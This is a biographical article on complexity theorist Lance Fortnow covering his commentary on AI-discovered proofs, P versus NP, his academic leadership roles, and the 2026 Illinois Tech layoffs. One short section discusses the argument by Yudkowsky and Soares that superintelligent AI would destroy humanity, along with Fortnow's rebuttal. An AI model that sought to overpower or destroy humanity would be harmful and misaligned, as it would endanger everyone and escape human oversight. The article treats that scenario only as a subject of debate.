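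Fortnow also described the limits of machine learning in 2022. He wrote that it seemed unable to learn simple arithmetic, and that his "dream task," having an AI system fill in and verify the informal proofs in one of his papers, was a long way off. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, published on November 4, 2026, he returned to that passage and wrote that he had failed to imagine AI models finding the proofs themselves in less than five years. He added that he was running out of real-world problems, apart from breaking codes, that still needed P = NP. His 2022 forecast got the direction of progress right but underestimated its speed, and AI has supplied one of the most striking benefits once expected from P = NP, the discovery of proofs.

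The other half of Optiland, secure cryptography, looks less certain. On November 27, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that the AI labs would soon release a major breakthrough in theoretical code-breaking, but that it posed no imminent danger to systems in use. He thought it would be "astonishing" luck if every current protocol survived the new AI mathematicians unharmed. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on weaknesses they had found and also said these posed no immediate threat.

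Fortnow has apparently not compared Optiland with these findings. They weaken one of his original reasons for it, that the new methods had done little to break codes, but they don't refute it, since deployed cryptography still works. Even a serious break wouldn't necessarily mean that P equals NP. Factoring is not known to be NP-complete, so a fast factoring algorithm could break a widely used form of encryption and leave P versus NP open.

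### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Fortnow spent much of autumn 2026 explaining what the new AI proofs did and did not establish. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI released its refutation of the hypothesis shortly before Anthropic did.

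In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow predicted that computer scientists would probably not disprove such assumptions "in the near future." One of his examples was a stronger version of the hypothesis, which has now been disproved too. But he also warned that nobody could be completely confident in these assumptions, and his prediction held for ten years.

Fortnow explained the limits of the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Many theorems have the form "if the hypothesis is true, then this problem is hard." Those problems may still be hard, but the theorems no longer give a reason to think so. The algorithm also doesn't improve on existing methods for the traveling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates so many variables that the gain disappears.

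A week later, Fortnow wrote that the method "will never beat" conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), the technique behind leading solvers, for solving Satisfiability in practice. A CDCL solver guesses values for variables until it reaches a contradiction, identifies which guesses caused it, and adds a rule that prevents it from repeating that combination.

Fortnow gave no argument for this verdict, but the running time of OpenAI's algorithm supports it. The time is 2 raised to a constant times n log log n / √(log n), apart from a polynomial factor. Suppose the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. With 65,536 variables, log n is 16, and both √16 and log 16 equal 4, so the exponent is n, the same as for trying every assignment. It falls to n/2 only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. "Never" is a stronger claim, because it also covers improvements that nobody has found.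 By November 28 there was a simpler refutation, which John D. Cook (2026) described in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, though a simpler proof need not give a faster algorithm.

### What VP ≠ VNP means for P versus NP

On November 23 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, checked in Lean, software that mechanically verifies each step of a proof. The next day, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow called it the year's most important result in computational complexity "for now."

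The result separates two formulas that look almost the same. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent, the quantity behind the December 1989 protocol, is ad + bc. Unlike the permanent, the determinant has a known efficient algorithm. Valiant suggested in the 1970s that this difference in difficulty might be easier to prove for algebraic circuits, which can only add and multiply. VP contains, roughly, the polynomials that small algebraic circuits can compute, and VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials. Over ordinary numbers, the permanent is the hardest member of VNP, so VP and VNP differ exactly when no small algebraic circuit computes it.

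Anthropic proved that such a circuit needs size at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0. Any polynomial nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), so this bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but it is still far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method uses. OpenAI released a proof later the same day with the smaller exponent 5/4, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. He noted that theorists had regarded the problem as a warmup for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

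In his 2009 survey, Fortnow was hopeful about geometric complexity theory, a program begun by Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni. It aimed to use algebraic geometry to separate the permanent from the determinant and then move on to P versus NP. But Anthropic's proof uses almost no algebraic geometry. It relies partly on diagonalization, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Fortnow declined to guess what this means for the program.

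He was firmer about P versus NP, concluding that it remained "far out of reach for man or machine." Algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computation, so a proof of their limits would not necessarily apply to P versus NP. He illustrated the gap with two problems. Deciding whether a simple logical circuit ever outputs "true" is NP-complete, but the algebraic counterpart, deciding whether a VP circuit computes anything other than the zero polynomial, is easy with randomness because a nonzero polynomial rarely equals zero at a random point.

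### Three beliefs and their critics

On December 3, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow listed three beliefs that he said had not wavered in the AI age: that P does not equal NP, that he will not see a proof in his lifetime, by person or machine, and that he would be happy to be wrong about either.

His second belief rests on how much a proof would have to rule out. In June, in *Respect the P v NP Problem*, he had illustrated this with an absurd method that Gasarch invented for finding groups of mutual friends, a problem called Clique. The method computes numbers called eigenvalues from the table of friendships and compares two whose positions in the list are prime. It doesn't work, but a proof that P ≠ NP must exclude it along with infinitely many others. In December he used the example of neural networks. A proof would have to show that no setting of a network's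 weights solves Clique efficiently. He compared sending language models at P versus NP to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon.

A reader named Patrick replied that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months. He compared P versus NP to the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which also seemed to require ruling out endless possibilities until mathematicians proved it with methods unavailable when Kepler posed it. Patrick's comparison is an answer to Fortnow's point about infinitely many algorithms, since mathematicians often prove statements about infinitely many things, but not to his other point, that nobody has a viable approach. Still, the lack of an approach today is weak evidence about what will happen over the rest of a lifetime, especially when AI has been finding proofs faster than Fortnow expected.

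In June, Fortnow wrote of a "huge chasm" between the combinatorial conjectures AI was settling and the Millennium Prize problems. On September 1, Gasarch promised to write about AI once it solved one of those problems, and Fortnow answered, "That might not be for a while" (Gasarch, 2026, *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*). OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution a week later. By November, Fortnow had given up predicting what AI would prove next, except on P versus NP.

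The third belief started an argument about cryptography. Fortnow wrote that he would prefer P to equal NP, with an efficient algorithm, even though this would destroy current cryptography. He called that worry short-term thinking, because the same algorithm could help cure diseases. Gasarch replied in the comments that cryptography would be broken during a transition period, and he doubted that civilization would come through it in good shape. The two may agree about the eventual benefits, but Fortnow doesn't explain in his argument how to survive the transition.

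### Proofs, teaching and hiring

Fortnow expected early on that computers would check proofs. He predicted in *Our Days Are Numbered* (January 2025) that AI would soon translate well-written proofs into Lean, leaving referees to judge whether a result was worth publishing. In June 2026 he was more doubtful about his own field, because he couldn't get an AI system to produce a full Lean proof of even a trivial fact about P. Three months later, he wrote in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* that nobody needed to write Lean code by hand anymore. He noticed that mathematicians were using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before explaining it properly.

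A verified proof can still be hard to read. When OpenAI published its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, Fortnow asked Anthropic's model Claude for a better-written version and got one, according to Gasarch. Gasarch also pointed out that Lean can't check whether someone has correctly translated the intended theorem into its language.

Fortnow changed his teaching methods after returning to the classroom in fall 2025. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), he wrote that he could no longer devise problems that undergraduates could solve and AI could not. So he graded homework on completion and replaced take-home exams, which he preferred, with supervised exams that banned electronics. He graded the midterms himself, then asked AI to grade a few and got similar scores. He also changed how he presented NP-completeness. Textbooks once treated it as a reason to give up on a problem, but with good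 practical solvers it has become a reason to try another approach.

In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), Fortnow reviewed the experimental rules that STOC adopted for its 2027 meeting. He welcomed the return of authors' names to submissions, since someone must take responsibility for a paper. He understood the limit of five submissions per author but thought it might hurt students with very active advisers. Authors must also record a video of 20 to 30 minutes. Fortnow liked that this makes at least one author understand the paper but feared it would disadvantage non-native English speakers. The organizers exempted minor copyediting from the disclosure of AI use, but Fortnow wanted every paper to include a statement, even if only to say that the authors used no AI.

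Since before these AI tools existed, Fortnow has argued that computer science conferences should bring people together rather than serve as journals. He wrote that if anyone can generate a paper from a few prompts, the field needs to reconsider what its conferences are for.

He made a similar argument about hiring in *How Will We Judge?* (2026). Departments already relied too much on counting papers, and AI makes papers easier to produce. Disclosures won't show who did the work, because candidates will word them carefully once committees rely on them. Recommendation letters could help, but many now seem to be AI-generated. Fortnow suggested that AI could read applications more thoroughly than professors do, and even interview candidates about their research, though he suspected that departments would be uneasy about it. He recommended guidelines from a group of theory faculty, and asked why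 it had taken AI to put quality ahead of quantity. Under the guidelines, committees would consider at most three works written since July 2026 and test closely how well the candidate understands them.

### Whether machines want anything

Fortnow's clearest statement on AI risk is his October 1, 2025 post *Computers Don't Want*, a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity. Fortnow accepted that a sentient AI that wanted to destroy humanity could succeed, but he rejected the premise that people should reason about AI as if it had preferences. He wrote that computers follow instructions, and that people shouldn't mistake their inability to understand a complicated program for evidence that it has desires. He worried more about malicious use by humans and misplaced trust, and thought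 people could reduce those risks while continuing to develop the technology.

By Fortnow's own account, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that AI has no wants of its own and claim only that treating it as if it did is a good way to predict its behavior. A chess program doesn't want to win, but a player who assumes it does will predict its moves well. Pointing out that AI has no real desires therefore doesn't answer them. Fortnow would need to show that such predictions fail for advanced AI.

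Some readers objected that human brains may be computers too, yet people have desires. Fortnow replied a week later that people have something beyond computation, which he called a "soul" for lack of a better name. He admitted he couldn't prove this, and wrote that he did not believe AI models would ever have a soul.

He has written little about regulation. In the 2026 jobs post, he predicted that Democrats would "at best" slow AI's development after the November elections, but this was part of a forecast of the academic job market and he didn't propose a policy. In December he remarked that P = NP would bring progress without "the angst of LLMs that might rise up against us", but he didn't say whether he had changed his mind since *Computers Don't Want*.

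## Leading SIGACT, a school at Georgia Tech and a college at Illinois Tech

### Service to the field

From 2000 to 2004 Fortnow volunteered as editor of a column on complexity for the bulletin of the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science. SIGACT (2014), the ACM's special interest group for theoretical computer science, credited the column with leading to his blog. He also chaired the steering committee of the Conference on Computational Complexity, the specialty's annual meeting, for a record term from 2000 to 2006. He started the practice of sometimes holding the conference alongside STOC, which led to some of the best-attended meetings of both.

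SIGACT, which had about 1,300 professional members in 2009, organizes STOC and gives awards such as the Knuth Prize. Fortnow was its vice-chair from 2005 to 2009 and its chair from 2009 to 2012, then served three more years on the executive committee as past chair. In *Goodbye SIGACT and CRA* (2015), he wrote that he had attempted big changes and managed some smaller ones. STOC accepted a few more papers, added poster sessions and workshops, and tried a program committee with more than one tier. SIGACT created an award for the best student presentation and began giving the Knuth Prize and its service award every year. Fortnow acknowledged that only some of the changes had lasted, but did not specify which.

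Fortnow led the effort to create the journal ACM Transactions on Computation Theory, the most substantial item on his list, and was its first editor-in-chief, from 2007 to 2010. According to SIGACT, the journal filled a gap in the ACM's publications and was another step away from for-profit publishers.

He had less success with STOC. In 2015 he thought the main challenge was that no conference, including STOC, brought the theory community together anymore. He had long argued that conferences should do this, and as chair he was better placed than almost anyone to make it happen. He was glad to see others trying bigger changes.

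SIGACT gave Fortnow its Distinguished Service Prize in 2014, one of the awards he had helped make annual. The citation praises his "boundless energy" and mentions a Twitter feed he started for the group. The achievements it lists are specific and mostly match his own account, though prize citations are usually generous and Fortnow still sat on SIGACT's executive committee at the time.

From 2012 to 2015 he also served on the board of the Computing Research Association, which promotes computing research to industry and government. He most enjoyed meeting computer scientists from outside theory. In his farewell post he mentioned a recent memo in which the association urged departments to put quality ahead of quantity in hiring and promotion. He was still arguing for this in 2026.

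### Chairing a school at Georgia Tech

Georgia Tech appointed Fortnow chair of its School of Computer Science in 2012 after a year-long national search, according to the university's *College of Computing Hires Fortnow, Anton to Lead Schools*. He was the second chair of the school, which had gained that status in 2007.

In his CV, Fortnow reports overseeing 35 faculty, 12 staff and a $6 million budget, and hiring 17 new faculty. When he left in 2019, Georgia Tech counted 37 faculty. It reported that the number who had not yet come up for tenure had grown from five to 11, which supports Fortnow's claim to have brought in more junior faculty. It also said the school had added ten faculty in the past two years. If the two counts of new hires cover the same kinds of jobs, he made more than half of his hires in the last two of his seven years. Georgia Tech called the growth striking because there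 were five open jobs for every candidate.

It is harder to say how much credit he deserves for the research centers that opened while he was chair. Georgia Tech founded an institute for information security in 2015, followed by an institute for data science and a center for new kinds of computing hardware in 2016. The university mentioned all three in its account of his tenure, but described them as work outside the school that the school's faculty took part in. Fortnow doesn't list them among his achievements as chair.

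He is similarly modest about his role in the university's online master's degree in computer science, claiming only to have assisted in teaching. In Academic Influence's *How a massive open online course (MOOC) is changing higher education*, the dean of computing, Zvi Galil, traced the program to a 2012 visit by Sebastian Thrun, the founder of the online-course company Udacity. My Mooc, a course directory, lists Fortnow as co-instructor of a Udacity course on computability and complexity.

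Fortnow signed a five-year extension as chair in early 2017 but left two years into the new term. In Georgia Tech's *SCS Chair Agrees to Five-Year Extension* (2017), Galil, the dean, called him "an effective chair and leader" and praised the school's research productivity and funding. A dean's praise in a press release is weak evidence of what the faculty thought of him, though the extension suggests that the university wanted to keep him.

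### Founding a college of computing

In *The Next Chapter* (2019), Fortnow announced that he was returning to Chicago, where he had spent most of his academic career, to build up science and computing at Illinois Institute of Technology (Illinois Tech). He noted that Karl Menger, who taught there for many years, was the first to ask how hard the traveling salesman problem is, a question in Fortnow's own field.

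Fortnow took over the College of Science, the university's second-largest college, on August 15, 2019. On February 13, 2020, the trustees approved a new College of Computing, which opened on June 1 with Fortnow as founding dean. The College of Science closed, and its biology, chemistry and physics programs moved to another new college. Fortnow's biography page dates the founding deanship from June 2019, before he arrived at the university, but his CV has the correct year.

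Illinois Tech wanted every student, including those in law and architecture, to become fluent in computation and data. Moffitt reports in *New College of Computing to Drive Innovation in Education* that other universities already had colleges of computing, but Illinois Tech considered it rare to use one to bring computing into every discipline. Chris Gladwin, a trustee and the founder of the data-storage company Cleversafe, helped lead the effort and argued that the labor market needed graduates with these skills. The college combined computer science, applied mathematics, information technology and management, and industrial technology and management.

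Fortnow also wanted to rethink courses and degrees from the ground up and to offer alumni education throughout their careers, as he told Maughan and Moffitt in *College of Computing and Lewis College of Science and Letters Launch*.

By Fortnow's account, the college became the largest on campus by student degrees, with 64 faculty, 14 staff, a $15 million budget, $4.3 million in research spending and more than 3,000 on-campus students. He also lists an endowed innovation prize that led to several startups, and partnerships with high schools and community colleges. He does not mention computing courses for students in other fields or continuing education for alumni, so it is hard to tell how far those two plans got.

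Much of the growth probably depended on international master's students. Higher Ed Dive reported that enrollment across the university rose by more than 27 percent between 2022 and 2024. In fall 2025, six in ten of the university's graduate students came from abroad, according to Open Campus' *Illinois Institute of Technology cuts 160 faculty and staff* (2026). Foreign students typically pay higher tuition than Americans, so a university that enrolls many of them can grow quickly but is vulnerable if they stop coming.

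### Back to the faculty

Fortnow stepped down as dean in June 2025, after thirteen years in administration. In *A Professor Again* (2025), he wrote that he would teach introductory theory that fall, his first course since 2018, and spend most of a spring sabbatical at Oxford. He hoped to write another book. He expected returning to traditional complexity research to be hard because the field had changed so much, and planned instead to study how AI affects the way people think about computation.

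He was pleased to have no boss. He now reported to a department chair who had reported to him a few days earlier, and, as he put it, "tenure protects my job." From January to March 2026 he was a visiting fellow at Magdalen College, Oxford.

### The layoffs of 2026

International enrollment dropped in the fall after Fortnow stepped down. On April 23, 2026, the university's president, Raj Echambadi, presented faculty and staff with a plan to merge its seven colleges into three, according to *Changes coming to Illinois Tech* (2026) in the student newspaper, TechNews. In mid-July Echambadi announced that he would ask the trustees to declare financial exigency, a formal state of financial crisis that allows a university to eliminate tenured positions.

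The faculty objected before the layoffs began. On July 21 the law school's faculty voted 37 to 1 for a motion of no confidence in the president and the provost, according to Perez (2026), in *Illinois Institute of Technology lays off 160 faculty and staff*. The faculty senate passed its own no-confidence resolution on July 27. TechNews reported the vote as 84 to 4, with five or six abstentions. The trustees continued to support the leadership.

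The layoff notices began the next day. Fortnow was on vacation in Idaho when he was invited to a meeting titled "Organizational Update" with a vice-provost and a human resources representative. He wrote in *Unexpected Unemployment* (2026) that he guessed what it meant. He packed up his office on August 10, the first day of orientation week, and was out of work on August 12. The timing fits an anonymous account in TaxProf Blog's *Illinois Institute of Technology declares “financial exigency” and begins firing faculty* that tenured professors received two weeks' notice and an offer of six weeks' severance pay.

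About 160 staff and faculty lost their jobs, including tenured and untenured professors. The deepest cuts were in computing, the sciences and engineering, according to TechNews. In ABC7 Chicago's *Illinois Tech layoffs raise concerns among students ahead of fall semester* (2026), a doctoral student said that he had been about a year from finishing his research when the university laid off his professor, and that his visa was now at risk. The university told Perez that it would not cancel classes because of the layoffs. TechNews later reported that many core classes in computing and engineering had been canceled.

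Faculty also questioned whether the university had followed its own rules. TaxProf Blog's source cited a passage in the faculty handbook that says tenured appointments normally continue unless certain things happen, such as the trustees declaring "extraordinary financial exigency." University leaders had announced that the trustees had approved a declaration of financial exigency, but the faculty's representatives had no copy of the resolution. On August 10 the senate called on the leadership to release the terms within five business days and to reinstate the dismissed faculty. As far as TechNews knew, the leadership had done neither.

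### Competing explanations

Fortnow blamed a large drop in foreign graduate students, which he attributed to changing visa requirements, anti-American sentiment, better opportunities in other countries, and a weaker job market for new master's graduates, partly because of AI. He also listed problems that universities share, including administrative bloat, reduced research grants and the falling number of college-age Americans. He wrote that Illinois Tech was one of the first technological research universities to eliminate tenured positions and wouldn't be the last.

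The university's explanation overlaps with his. It cited "demographic decline, research cutbacks, and severe restrictions on international students."

The enrollment figures support the part about international students. The university had 8,838 students in fall 2024 and 7,502 a year later. In *IIT is the canary in the coalmine*, Gasarch (2026) used ChatGPT to break down these totals. He gave 4,596 international students for 2024 and 2,141 for 2025, which he described as 42 percent of the total. Commenters noticed that this percentage doesn't match the count. A count of 3,141 would be 42 percent, so one digit is probably wrong. With that correction, international enrollment fell by 1,455 while domestic enrollment rose by 119. Gasarch's conclusion that a shortage of young Americans did not cause the 2025 drop still holds.

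Enrollment apparently fell much further in 2026. TechNews reported about 4,350 registered students for the fall, half as many as two years earlier. But its figure for 2025 is about 1,000 lower than the university's, so the two may not count the same students.

Critics mostly accept that the university was short of money but blame its leaders for making the crisis worse. The faculty senate acknowledged "extreme" financial difficulties and called the administration's response slow, opaque and apparently uninformed. TechNews blamed years of mismanagement and pointed to the president's salary, which it put at $800,000 before bonuses. A student's opinion piece in TechNews, *Illinois Tech’s leadership has failed us completely*, traced the money troubles to 2023, before the current visa restrictions, and criticized spending on a partnership with the online-course company Coursera and a new campus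 in Mumbai.

An anonymous reader of Fortnow's post asked him to stop blaming international enrollment, arguing that other universities faced the same conditions without dismissing tenured professors in every department. Illinois Tech's unusual exposure weakens this comparison, since international students made up about half of its enrollment in 2024. Higher Ed Dive also reported that the university ran operating surpluses in fiscal 2024 and 2025, which makes it harder to argue that it had been failing for years. But surpluses at the peak of international enrollment don't show that its leaders had prepared for a fall.

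The lost tuition is probably enough to explain why Illinois Tech had to make cuts. It doesn't explain why the university told people less than three weeks before classes began, or why the faculty knew so little about the decision, and the critics are most persuasive on these points. Fortnow explained the layoffs only in general terms and didn't discuss either point. When he left administration, he had promised to write more openly about how universities work, "at least in general terms."

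### After the College of Computing

The merger ended the College of Computing after six years. Its successor is a School of Computing within the College of Tech Futures, which also includes engineering, applied science and health. Industrial technology and management, one of the four original departments, joined business and law in another college.

Illinois Tech defended the new structure as a way for students and faculty to work across fields, and announced $76 million in gifts to support students and the reorganization. In 2020 the university had made a similar argument for creating a separate computing college. The merger therefore isn't clear evidence that Fortnow's college failed, especially since financial pressure also drove the restructuring.

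Fortnow wrote that he would be okay but that many of his colleagues urgently needed jobs, some of them to stay in the United States. He offered to pass along openings in any discipline. He doesn't appear to have announced a new position since then. In *AI and Manufacturing Redux* (2026), he wrote that at a manufacturing trade show in September he picked up his last badge with "Illinois Tech" on it, which he had ordered before the layoffs.
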